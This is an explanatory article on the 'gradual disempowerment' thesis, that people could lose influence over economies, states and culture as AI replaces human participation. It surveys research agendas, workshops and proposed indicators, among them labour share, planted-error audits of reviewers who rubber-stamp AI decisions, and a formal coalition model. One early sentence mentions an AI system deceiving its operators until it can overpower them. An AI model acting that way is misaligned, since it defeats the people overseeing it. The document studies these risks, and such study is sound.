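# Research agendas proposed in response to gradual disempowerment

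## What is gradual disempowerment, and what responses have been proposed?

Gradual disempowerment is the incremental and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces human participation in them. The idea took its present form in January 2025, when Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its civilisation without any AI system seizing power. Six people wrote the paper: Jan Kulveit, of a research group at Charles University in Prague; Raymond Douglas, of Telic Research; Nora Ammann, of ARIA, a British government research funding agency; Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus; and the academics David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, and David Duvenaud, of the University of Toronto. All six have since organised or contributed to projects and meetings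 that grew out of the paper.

Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as a process in which companies, governments and private people hand tasks to AI because AI does them better or more cheaply, and those who refuse fall behind those who don't. Each decision can be sensible for whoever makes it, but together they can still leave people with little say over what happens to them. Writing about catastrophic risk from AI usually concerns events that this process doesn't involve, in which either someone uses AI to do something terrible, such as building a biological weapon, or an AI system with aims of its own deceives its operators until it can overpower them.

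Much technical work on AI safety aims at single-principal alignment, which means making one AI system do what one operator, a person or an organisation, intends. Even if that work succeeded completely, a company could still replace its accountants with a perfectly obedient AI system. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

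### The argument in six steps

The authors use "alignment" more widely than most AI researchers do. For them it is the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, and the system can be a piece of software or a societal system, meaning a large structure such as the economy, a state or a culture that people act through and that shapes their lives. They do not claim that today's societal systems are just. Their claim is that certain mechanisms keep these systems roughly in line with what people want, and that AI threatens the mechanisms. In outline:

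1. At present, societal systems broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two mechanisms hold them in place. *Explicit alignment* is steering on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. *Implicit alignment* comes from dependence: the system serves people because it cannot run without their work and cooperation.
3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both mechanisms weaken. Human influence, the degree to which what people want and do changes what a system produces, declines, and the results may drift.
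4. Societal systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people. AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can worsen misalignment in the rest.
6. If several of them drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme unable to keep themselves alive. The authors count this as an existential catastrophe.

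Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee as their economic example. Someone in a rich country can buy one on almost any street because farmers, shippers and baristas keep up the supply, mostly out of self-interest. The customer can pay for it because they earn wages from their own work. Workers and consumers are largely the same people. Kulveit and colleagues cite two American figures that reflect this. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century.

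If AI does the farming, the shipping and the customer's own job, coffee may well become cheaper to produce. But the customer no longer earns wages, and unless they have another source of income, their wish for coffee will no longer have much influence on decisions about what to grow. This can happen without anyone disliking coffee drinkers or disobeying an instruction.

Kulveit and colleagues follow the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in explaining why AI would have this effect when earlier machines did not. A calculator automated arithmetic, but people still had to decide what to calculate and what the answer meant. AI can increasingly do that too, so workers have no obvious harder task to move into. The rest of the argument depends heavily on this premise. If AI turns out mostly to make human workers more productive, they will keep earning wages and implicit alignment will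 persist in the economy.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also gives reasons to expect that firms will hand over work quickly once they can. Firms can copy a trained AI system for the cost of computing power, whereas a person takes years to train. Employers owe human staff minimum wages, safe conditions and social security contributions, and owe AI systems almost nothing comparable. Expecting automation can also speed it up. A student who thinks a profession will soon vanish has less reason to train for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more attractive.

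The same reasoning applies to states, which need citizens to pay taxes and to staff the offices, the police and the army. Even a dictatorship needs people to run its security services, and those people can refuse an order. AI that collects revenue, drafts laws and patrols streets would remove much of that dependence. Cultural ideas, too, have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them. This limits how long a very harmful ideology can last. If AI systems can write, spread and select ideas among themselves, that limit would no longer apply.

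Kulveit and colleagues remark that implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. This also makes the argument hard to test. It rests on economic reasoning and historical comparison, and the closest real cases involve states or social classes that became less dependent on ordinary people but still needed them.

The paper distinguishes two possible end states by how bad they would be. In *relative disempowerment*, people keep their wealth and comfort, perhaps with more of both than today, but their share of economic and political influence shrinks. GDP grows, crime falls, and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI for advice about what the law is and what it should become. The paper compares this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more productive than ever but have little influence over the states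 around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs despite the world's nominal wealth, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is weaker than the rest of the argument. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud called it one of the "fuzzier parts" of the story and allowed that humans might collect some small rent forever. He worried that owners who neither produce anything nor understand the machine economy would be in a very vulnerable position. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but it still missed most of the new wealth. The aristocrats did not starve, however, so their case fits relative disempowerment much better than absolute.

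### Why protecting one system can weaken another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the checks and balances between societal systems can also be used to weaken human influence. Governments regulate markets, voters replace governments, and public opinion restrains both, but companies can influence governments and the public in turn. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape public policy and attitudes. A business sector that no longer needs workers could use its profits to lobby for rules that favour further automation, and earn more profits to lobby with. Kulveit and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement, meaning that loss of human influence in one societal system makes loss in the others more likely.

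More troublingly, a well-meant remedy can weaken citizens' position. The most natural response to mass automation is for the state to tax AI profits and pay every citizen an income. Before automation, the government depends on taxes from people's work, which gives it a reason to keep them educated, productive and reasonably willing to cooperate. Afterwards, its revenue comes from AI companies. Citizens can still buy things, so the economic problem looks solved, but they now depend on payments from a state that no longer needs their taxes.

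Their only remaining protection is the explicit alignment of the state through its elections and laws, while the state can also replace its officials and soldiers with AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden because protecting people in one societal system has made them depend more on another that is itself at risk. Extending the example in the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud argued that where a public payment is the only income, people get ahead by persuading the government to give their group more of it, and if the total is fixed, any group's gain is a loss for the others. He added that the total might not be fixed, which would make this conclusion less secure.

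The historical evidence for the shifted burden comes from rentier states, countries whose governments live on oil or similar income. "Gradual Disempowerment" cites work in which such governments grow more independent of their citizens and use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. Norway has a great deal of oil and a responsive government, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its citizens still work and pay taxes. Its example therefore doesn't show what would happen in a country where hardly anyone worked or paid taxes. At most, these cases suggest that governments with income from elsewhere can more easily become unresponsive to their people, and that institutions built beforehand can prevent this.

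Redistribution may still be necessary, but it may not be sufficient, because it shifts the burden to another system. The same doubt applies to other remedies. If governments regulate AI-made culture to protect the public from manipulation, they gain power over what the public sees. If citizens gain more direct control over the state, the state becomes more exposed to whatever is manipulating the citizens. So even when a proposal works well within one system, such as the economy, it is still necessary to check which other system now carries the burden.

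Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it. AI companies already have a commercial reason to resist regulation, and governments have a military reason to stay ahead of their rivals. "Gradual Disempowerment" notes that some individuals are working, for their own reasons, to reduce the stigma attached to romances with AI companions.

### Four families of response

The paper ends with proposals in four families, and the authors think an adequate response would need progress in all of them.

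The most modest family of responses is to *measure human influence*. It calls for indicators of how much influence people have in each societal system, such as the share of GDP that AI produces, and for early warning of feedback between systems, for instance through lobbying. Three research questions underlie the whole effort: how to tell AI that extends a person's abilities from AI that displaces the person's influence, whether there are thresholds beyond which the loss of influence becomes critical, and how to know whether an intervention has worked.

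Other proposals would *limit AI influence* directly. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, or tax AI revenues and spend the money on keeping people in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such rules sacrifice some of the value AI would produce, and that the more value is sacrificed, the more a company gains by evading the rules. A country that adopts them alone may also lose ground to countries where people have already lost their influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect these measures to serve mostly as stopgaps.

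Proposals to *strengthen human influence* aim to help people keep up. They include faster and more representative democratic procedures, a requirement that AI output in fields such as law stay understandable to humans, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. One proposal that recurs in later work is the AI delegate, an AI system that represents a person's interests in negotiation, administration or politics. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns about these proposals too, because more direct control by citizens would not necessarily serve them better in the long run, since cultural pressures can change what they want.

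The last of the four responses is *system-wide alignment*, which means keeping a whole society of interacting people and AI systems responsive to human interests. Kulveit and colleagues call this "ecosystem alignment" and propose drawing on systems ecology, institutional economics and complexity science. It is the vaguest of the four, but the others depend on it to define a goal. Governments can use indicators to measure how far they have moved from that goal, and limits on AI to avoid moving further, only if someone has said what the goal is. Kulveit and colleagues admit that there is no compelling picture of a society that uses highly capable AI throughout and still leaves people with meaningful influence.

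According to the paper's summary, "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, so the four families of responses are best read as places to look for one.

### From a warning to a set of agendas

Readers of the paper mostly wanted to know what to do. On 29 May 2025, Douglas replied under his forum name, Raymond D, with *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a list of projects he would do himself if he had far more time. The list favors breadth over depth, and he guessed that a capable undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the topics in 10 to 20 hours. He also promised comments to the first ten people who sent him a plan of under a page.

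The list falls into three groups. The conceptual projects include working out how gradual disempowerment would interact with other dangers from AI. Douglas gives the example of a single nationalised AI laboratory, which would probably reduce racing between developers, and so the risk of a badly aligned system, but might make a coup easier and weaken citizens relative to their government. He also asks someone to develop the strongest versions of the objections to the original paper, including that aligned AI will solve the problem for us, or that total wealth will grow faster than the human share of it shrinks.

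In another conceptual project, Douglas wants to work out which parts of the problem would remain under a world government strong enough to end competition between states and firms. Many people took the paper to be about competition, which Douglas thinks misses part of it. Some of the problem would remain without competition, because a technology can feed people's self-destructive drives without giving anyone a competitive advantage, as certain drugs do.

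The second group is in social science. Economic models often take property rights and currency for granted. Douglas wants researchers to treat them as things that can fail, and to study historical transfers of power, such as the Meiji Restoration in Japan, the East India Company's rule in India and the decline of the British aristocracy. This group also includes indicators, which he describes as the project he most wishes he could take on but is not pursuing.

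The remaining projects are technical. They include simulations in which hundreds of AI agents interact, a formal theory of how a civilisation and its members shape each other, and benchmarks that reward AI for working well with people instead of replacing them. Douglas's own work focused on describing positive futures that are both coherent and feasible, and on working out how AI could improve mediation, bargaining and collective decisions.

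*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presented the argument as a shorter position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, in July 2025. It kept the original reasoning and the call for both technical and governance research. The conference brought the idea to an audience of machine-learning researchers, but the paper added no new evidence.

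A series of three workshops concerns what happens after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit organised the first, on 14 July 2025, according to notes by Schaeffer, an attendee (2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). Its announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, included the question of whether aligning single AIs to single humans could be enough to solve global coordination problems. This is the point at issue in the dispute over single-principal alignment.

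The talks that day, listed in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, show how wide the field had already become. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe on how technological competition can push states to treat their own citizens worse. Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, replied to that work with an evolutionary game theory model in which citizens' welfare can survive if only two states compete. Fazl Barez of Oxford sorted AI capabilities by whether they strengthen states or citizens. Tianyi Alex Qiu of Peking University studied feedback between what AI writes and what people then write. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation spoke on how democratic institutions might use AI delegates.

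Duvenaud thought no speaker at the workshop had described an especially plausible scenario in which human interests are respected after AGI. The organisers' *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes the best available plan as "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". Duvenaud also worried that the workshop would make it look as if experts were calm and had the problem under control.

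The organisers of the second workshop, in San Diego on 3 December 2025, asked participants to assume that AI will eventually transform society and that people will be able to control or align it, and then to consider what comes next. The draft programme in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* brought in staff of companies that build advanced AI, with Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind on resisting disempowerment and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic on the difference between automating work and augmenting it. It also listed Korinek on economics and Turan on concrete mechanisms for a slow loss of control.

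The organisers announced the third workshop for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley. The planned speakers, listed in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, included Krueger on how a pause in AGI development would work and Seb Krier on bargaining through AI at large scale. The announcement still included the question of whether any stable outcomes preserve human values that bring no competitive advantage, which had appeared in nearly the same form in the first workshop's announcement a year earlier.

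In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud named several projects already under way. Turan and others were trying to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much influence people are losing. Duvenaud was working with Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models, on language models that learn only from text written before a certain year, in order to test forecasting methods. Researchers can train a model on text up to 1930, ask it about the headlines of 1940, and adjust the method until the forecasts improve. They can then apply the same method to a model trained on text up to 2025 and ask about 2035. The interview also covers AI constitutions, which would give the written principles inside AI systems something like the standing of national constitutions, and Workshop Labs, which aims to let people create and own digital copies of their expertise.

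Wiblin suggested that the subject was still at a "beta" stage, with much work left to establish which effects are strong and which can be dropped. Duvenaud agreed and said he was a computer scientist doing amateur work that he hoped would provoke sociologists, historians and economists into doing it better.

People outside the original group have started to work on parts of the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how AI use affects the beliefs, values and actions of individual users, and connects this to gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile for people choosing a career, rates the issue as potentially very important and says it is unclear what anyone could do about it. By 19 October 2026 the idea had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

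Progress on the basic research questions has been slower. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) examines gradual disempowerment in armed forces and repeats the 2025 paper's three questions about measurement as the current priorities. Even for military AI alone, it calls for exploratory research towards a formal framework to clearly define gradual disempowerment.

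## How could we tell whether people are losing influence over economies and governments?

National statistics include no figure for human influence. Researchers who want to know whether it is falling have to choose measurable indicators of it and then show that they are reliable. Kulveit and colleagues listed candidates for the economy, the state and culture. Statistical offices have collected a few of these for decades, but for others nobody has settled what to count. According to *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, there are still no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making.

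### Wages, spending and corporate decisions

Labour's share of GDP is the best measured of the candidate indicators. It is the fraction of national income that people receive for working rather than as profit, interest or rent. In the argument about implicit alignment, it is a proxy for how much the economy still depends on people. Most rich countries publish it, though statisticians have to guess how much of a self-employed plumber's income is pay for work and how much is a return on the van and tools.

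The labour share can mislead in both directions. It can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as rising rents or weaker competition between firms. It can also stay high while people lose influence. If the law required a human signature on every loan, a bank might pay thousands of people to sign whatever its AI system had decided. Their wages would count as labour income, as would the very high salaries of a few hundred AI engineers.

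Kulveit and colleagues want AI's share of GDP to be tracked separately from both labour and capital. It would measure how much of the economy's output comes from machines that do the thinking as well as the work. National accounts don't have this category, and they record AI together with other software, servers and purchased services.

Even an accurate figure for AI's share of GDP could understate how much work AI does, because GDP measures work by its price. Suppose a firm replaces an accountant who costs £50,000 a year with an AI service that costs £500. The AI system now does all the accounting, but its recorded contribution is a hundredth of the accountant's. If AI keeps getting cheaper, its share of GDP could stay small, or even shrink, while people hand over more work to it.

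The share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI would be a more direct measure of what people are worried about. As long as human executives decide where to build and whom to hire, other people can lobby, persuade or sue them. No regular data on this share exist, though case studies offer a little evidence about lower levels of the firm. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an April 2026 MIT report on more than 20 companies. In the AI applications the MIT group examined, workers supervised automated systems more and operated processes by hand less, with no consistent change in the skills they needed. These findings describe workers' duties but don't show who sets a company's direction.

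It is also hard to say when AI has "mainly" made a decision. Suppose an AI system assesses 200 sites for a factory and gives the board a shortlist of three. The minutes will record that the directors chose the site, although the system ruled out 197 sites they never saw. Benjamin Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls this agenda control and considers it the subtlest way for people to lose influence.

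Unsupervised AI spending is the total that AI systems spend without a person approving each purchase, used as a proxy for control over resources. Banks and payment companies could in principle measure it, but no public data series exists. The total would probably be large when measurement began, because traders and advertisers have for many years let software buy shares and advertising slots within budgets that people set. A company could also reduce its figure to zero by having an employee approve purchases in bulk.

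### Laws, courts, security forces and culture

The complexity of legislation is a proxy for whether people can still understand the rules they live under. The data is easy to get, since many countries put their statutes online and anyone can count the words and cross-references. But tax law became unreadable for most citizens long before AI could draft any of it, so the starting level is already high. Legislators could also use AI to write short, clear laws while relying on it to decide what the laws should do, in which case the indicator would improve as their influence declined.

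Using AI in courts, policy and security could remove particular human checks. People can contest the state's actions in court, officials can object to a bad policy before it takes effect, and soldiers can refuse an order. Some governments publish lists of the algorithms their agencies use, but these lists usually leave out the military and intelligence services, where refusal may matter most. Simply counting systems would also be misleading, because software that transcribes hearings would count the same as software that advises on bail, although only the bail software affects who goes to prison.

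A cruder measure of people's political influence is the share of government revenue that comes from taxing their work, which is already available in public budgets. This measure follows from the comparison with rentier states. Sales taxes are harder to interpret because, if citizens live on payments from the state, the sales tax they pay appears to come from them but is money the government gave them.

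In culture, the proposed indicator is the share of widely consumed material that AI makes, as a proxy for how much ideas still depend on people to create and spread them. Researchers can estimate parts of this share with software that detects AI text or images, but the software makes mistakes, and people and AI now make much work together. The restriction to widely consumed material matters because a million AI songs that nobody plays would greatly raise AI's share of songs produced without changing what people listen to.

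Authorship is also only part of cultural influence, since an algorithm can decide which human songs anyone hears. *Memetic Capture* (2026) therefore proposes an index with four parts:

- *Production* is one minus the AI-made share of output, weighted across areas of culture.
- *Selection* is the share of curation decisions with meaningful human oversight, with more weight for channels that reach more people.
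- *Participation* compares the time people spend interacting with one another with the time they spend interacting with AI.
- *Diversity* compares the variety of AI-made culture with that of the human culture in the same place.

The diversity part uses Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly things spread across categories. If a fraction *p* of the output falls in each category, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all categories. Human songs divided evenly among four languages have an entropy of 2 bits, and AI songs divided evenly between two have 1 bit. *Memetic Capture* specifies a score that equals 1 when AI output is at least as diverse as the human baseline and falls towards 0 as it becomes more uniform. The simplest formula that does this divides the AI entropy by the human entropy and caps the result at 1, which gives 0.5 for these songs. But a single company could get a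 perfect score by setting its model to produce equal amounts in every language, even if none of the speakers had a say in what it produced.

### What researchers track now

The most complete public data come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which tracks AI's economic effects in general. When the lab launched the project in June 2026, it argued that traditional statistics can miss real shifts or show them late, because AI changes work task by task and can benefit consumers in ways that prices don't capture. The lab updated its findings in August.

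One part of the project, the Canaries Dashboard, uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six American workers. It follows a fixed group of 25,000 firms, which had 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The lab ranks more than 730 occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI and compares employment across five groups of them.

The differences are modest for workers of all ages combined. Between November 2022 and April 2026, their employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, who made up 7.4% of the sample, employment shrank by 3.8% a year in exposed occupations, a total fall of about 12%, and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Employment fell among young software developers and customer service workers and rose among young home health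 aides.

The monthly figures fluctuate, so a change of about one point from one month to the next is weak evidence. According to ADP Research, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. For July, Nela Richardson reported a fall of 3.0% in *Canaries Dashboard*, the 34th consecutive month of decline. Across all ages, employment in highly exposed jobs went from a 0.2% fall in June to a 0.1% rise in July. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026) still listed slower growth in the most exposed occupations among its notable findings in its 21 October update.

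Economists disagree about whether AI is responsible. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the study behind the dashboard, presents its results as descriptive, not causal. Some of the divergence began before generative AI, and it is stronger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also lists several studies that point away from AI as the cause. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern by age, but the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged AI use. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work could explain a drop in junior hiring.

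One of the lab's results bears on the difference between AI that extends people's abilities and AI that displaces them. The lab used data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to separate occupations where users hand over whole tasks from those where they work through tasks with the AI. Employment of young workers was weaker where handing over tasks made up more of the use, while collaborative use had no clear relationship with employment. This is a correlation in one sample, and jobs are only one source of influence, but it suggests that how people use AI is worth measuring separately from how much they use it.

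The second Stanford dashboard, the Transformation Tracker, grades 12 statistics for signs that the American economy is heading towards explosive growth. In this scenario, machines replace workers so well that investing in more machines is enough to sustain growth. As of May 2026, the lab saw strong evidence in two statistics, mild evidence in three and none in seven, and concluded that there was no decisive evidence overall.

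As part of its grading, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* converts shares, such as capital's share of income, to logits because shares cannot go above 100%. The logit of a share *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which has no upper limit. A rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the logit, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. The measure is therefore much more sensitive when capital's share is near 100% and people would be earning almost nothing from work.

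Capital's share of income is one of the two indicators with strong evidence, and the one most closely related to gradual disempowerment, because labour's share falls as capital's rises. However, the lab describes this rise as a long-running trend, so much of it must predate today's AI. Growth in total factor productivity, the output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, shows no break from recent levels. Computing equipment's share of business equipment is graded as mild evidence because it has climbed back to its level in the early 2000s.

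The Transformation Tracker could also miss gradual disempowerment. People might lose influence in a country whose economy grows at 2% a year if officials and executives deferred to AI. And an economy could grow explosively while its citizens kept firm control of the state, at least for a time.

The third dashboard, the Adoption Monitor, collects surveys of AI use. Self-reported use has generally risen, although some recent studies of workplace use show a decline. Firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia expect to use more AI over the next three years in every application covered except text generation.

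Two other efforts are explicitly about gradual disempowerment. *Tracking AI Influence* is a small public website whose stated purpose is to gather metrics on AI's influence over important functions of society. It has places for three key indicators and a feed of recent news. The more ambitious effort is the Gradual Disempowerment Index that Turan and others planned. In October 2026, the website of Kulveit and colleagues listed the chapters of their paper but not this index.

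Anyone who builds such an index must decide how to combine its parts, and the shifted burden makes this choice important. Suppose human influence scores 0.9 out of 1 in the economy, in culture and in the courts, but 0.1 in the security forces. The ordinary average is 0.7, which looks tolerable. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, penalises the low score more and gives 0.52. A reader couldn't tell from either number that soldiers had become unnecessary, so the index would have to show the separate scores too.

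Researchers are also looking for a single trend with predictive power. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine lead a research stream on the "intelligence curse" at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The intelligence curse is the idea that governments and companies will invest less in people once AI earns their income for them. MATS describes the goal as something like "a METR graph for job loss" (*Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine*). METR is a research group known for a chart of how long a task AI systems can complete, which forecasters extrapolate.

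### Adoption is not disempowerment

Most of these indicators measure how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, objects that many proposals fail to separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they have not necessarily lost anything important, and many will be pleased with how much they can now build. The objection is correct and applies to nearly everything in the previous sections, except perhaps the labour share and the tax share, which measure dependence on people more directly.

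The post proposes keeping the adoption figures and adding evidence that helps to interpret them. Social scientists could interview people who use AI in a given job to find out what they still decide. People could also report whether they feel less in control. *I started with a workplace question*, another forum post, draws on a small survey of this kind. It covered how briefly people review AI output, how often they defer to it, and whether they would struggle to work without it. The author wondered whether the answers were early, small-scale signs of gradual disempowerment.

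Self-reports are easy to collect, but they may miss a loss of influence that people enjoy. Anthropic found that users tend to rate potentially disempowering exchanges favourably at the time. A comment under *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, where people live very well but have no real power over the AI Minds that run everything. The commenter wonders whether these people are empowered, or pets, or both, and a satisfaction survey would not answer that question.

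Another test is whether people can predict what a system will do. A researcher could show a purchasing manager 20 new cases, ask what the AI system will recommend in each, and compare the manager's answers with the system's recommendations. The forum post gives the example of an artist, who is empowered if they can realise a particular vision. Someone who prompts an image generator and keeps the picture they like best is closer to a curator. But people can also predict a system they don't control, just as a prisoner can know exactly what the guards will do.

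The post also considers formal measures of power, which roughly count how many different goals a person could achieve from their current position. Someone with a remote control for the universe would score extremely well on such a measure, but would not be very empowered if nobody had explained what the buttons do.

### Planted errors

The most practical suggestion in the post is to check whether human reviewers are rubber-stamping AI decisions by sending them some that they ought to reject. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans and records whether the screeners notice.

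Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each make 1,000 purchases a month, and AI drafts 900 of each firm's decisions for a human reviewer to approve. An auditor plants ten errors among each firm's drafts, such as an order at triple the usual price. Alder's reviewers catch nine, and Birch's catch one. Suppose also that 40 of each firm's 900 real drafts contain a serious mistake, that reviewers catch real mistakes at the same rate as planted ones, and that they never reject a good draft.

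| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases that AI drafts | 90% | 90% |
| Planted errors caught | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Real mistakes caught | 36 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Real mistakes that go through | 4 | 36 |
| Drafts that reviewers override | 4% | 0.4% |

An adoption survey would record the firms Alder and Birch as identical, even though people still have a large effect on what Alder buys and almost none on what Birch buys. Birch's organisation chart nevertheless shows a human approving every order.

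Ten errors are a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 56% to nearly 100% for a firm that catches nine of the ten, and almost zero to 45% for a firm that catches one. This is enough to tell Alder from Birch, but not Alder from a firm that caught seven.

Companies could instead count overrides, which doesn't require planting anything. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, along with how much time they have to decide and how wide the system's authority is. *Memetic Capture* includes an override rate above some minimum in its definition of meaningful human oversight. But the rate depends on how good the AI is. If Alder's supplier improves the system so that only 10 drafts in 900 contain mistakes, reviewers who are as careful as before will catch nine, and the override rate will fall from 4% to 1%. Alder would then fail a 2% minimum,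 while Birch could pass by rejecting every fiftieth draft without reading it.

Planted errors avoid this problem because the auditor knows the right answer in advance, but they have limits. People tend to miss things more often when those things are rare, so planting errors frequently may make reviewers more alert than they normally are. An auditor can also only plant errors that a person could recognise. If AI purchasing became so sophisticated that no human could tell a good contract from a bad one, the test would stop working at about the time people most needed it.

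A commenter on the forum post adds that planted errors mostly test for failures someone has already thought of. The test would also miss cases where reviewers spot a problem but don't act on it because they fear legal liability, or where their organisation responds too slowly. It also doesn't cover decisions made above the reviewer's level. Even at Alder, an AI system might have decided which suppliers to consider and what the firm should buy.

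Results may also worsen over time, so a firm that passed the test once would have to keep repeating it. In an August 2026 position paper reported by EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that repeated requests for approval can wear down users' attention, and that long periods of automation can erode the skills they need for supervision.

AHA Labs' *Protect Decisions that are Yours to Make* proposes combining several of these methods. The project distinguishes three kinds of loss. People may be unable to follow how decisions around them are made, they may be unable to decide without AI, or they may decide freely but have no effect on the outcome. Its researchers plan to sort tasks into types, such as ranking and recommending, and then test how AI models behave under conditions known to impair human judgment, such as time pressure. Participants would share their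 real conversations with AI and fill in a short daily questionnaire, which would show how often people give up control in each type of task.

Multiplying severity by probability would then give an expected risk for each task. A failure that does 100 units of harm once in 1,000 decisions would score the same as one that does one unit once in ten. The planned metric sensibly gives weight to rare but severe failures. But it adds up separate decisions, while the central claim of gradual disempowerment concerns feedback between whole systems. Conversation logs also contain little evidence of whether a person's decision changed anything. AHA Labs planned to prototype monitoring tools in the second half of 2026 and start policy work in 2027.

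### Thresholds, gaming and reluctant governments

Even with a reliable indicator, someone has to decide what level should prompt action. Officials could set these warning levels now by convention. For example, a benefits agency might have to investigate whenever its reviewers caught fewer than 70% of planted errors. A tipping point, beyond which people could not recover their influence, is harder to locate because no society has passed one. The 2025 paper leaves open where it lies. One plausible sign of having passed it is that people can no longer take work back from AI systems. An organisation can test for this by switching its AI system off for a day and seeing what its staff can still do.

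Once money or legal permission depends on an indicator, people will start to manipulate it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. A government could split a complicated statute into ten short ones, and a company could pay people to sign things. Douglas lists this problem among his suggested projects and proposes a representative portfolio of indicators, with some allowance for things that are important but hard to measure. A portfolio helps because labour income, planted-error results and interviews are harder to fake together than separately. Auditors could also keep the timing and content of planted errors secret, which is impossible with a published statistic such as the labour share.

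Douglas also points out that governments might have an incentive to reduce human influence in the long term. A ministry that finds AI officials cheaper and less argumentative has little reason to pay for a study of how much influence citizens have lost. It might still publish employment figures, which it needs for planning, but not how often people successfully appeal automated decisions.

Independent data can get around some of this reluctance. The Stanford lab can follow employment every month because a private company holds the payroll records. Journalists and academics can survey workers, read public budgets and count the words in statutes. Planted-error tests need the tested organisation's cooperation, so a court or police force would have to agree to one or be legally required to accept it. Outsiders have the least access to the armed forces and intelligence services, where a government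 would gain the most from no longer needing people who might refuse orders.

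## Can shifts in who decides be measured formally?

In April 2026 the mathematician Alvin Moon and the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, both at RAND, proposed measuring human influence by counting the groups of decision-makers who can settle a choice by agreeing on it. By this measure, people lose influence when more of these groups need an AI system's agreement, or can decide without any person's agreement, regardless of how many people still take part.

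The model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes the basic problem as finding procedures that turn individual rankings of options, such as policies, election candidates or distributions of income, into a collective ranking.

### Coalitions that can settle a choice

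A *decisive coalition* is a set of decision-makers whose agreement is enough to settle a group's choice. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters* (2023) formally defines a coalition as decisive if, whenever all its members prefer *y* to *x*, the group also ranks *y* above *x*, whatever everyone else prefers. A *minimal coalition* is a decisive coalition that would stop being decisive if it lost any member.

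Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The *distribution of decisive coalitions* describes which groups can settle choices. *Minimal coalition size* is the number of members such a group needs. *Composition* is the mix of people and AI systems in the minimal coalitions.

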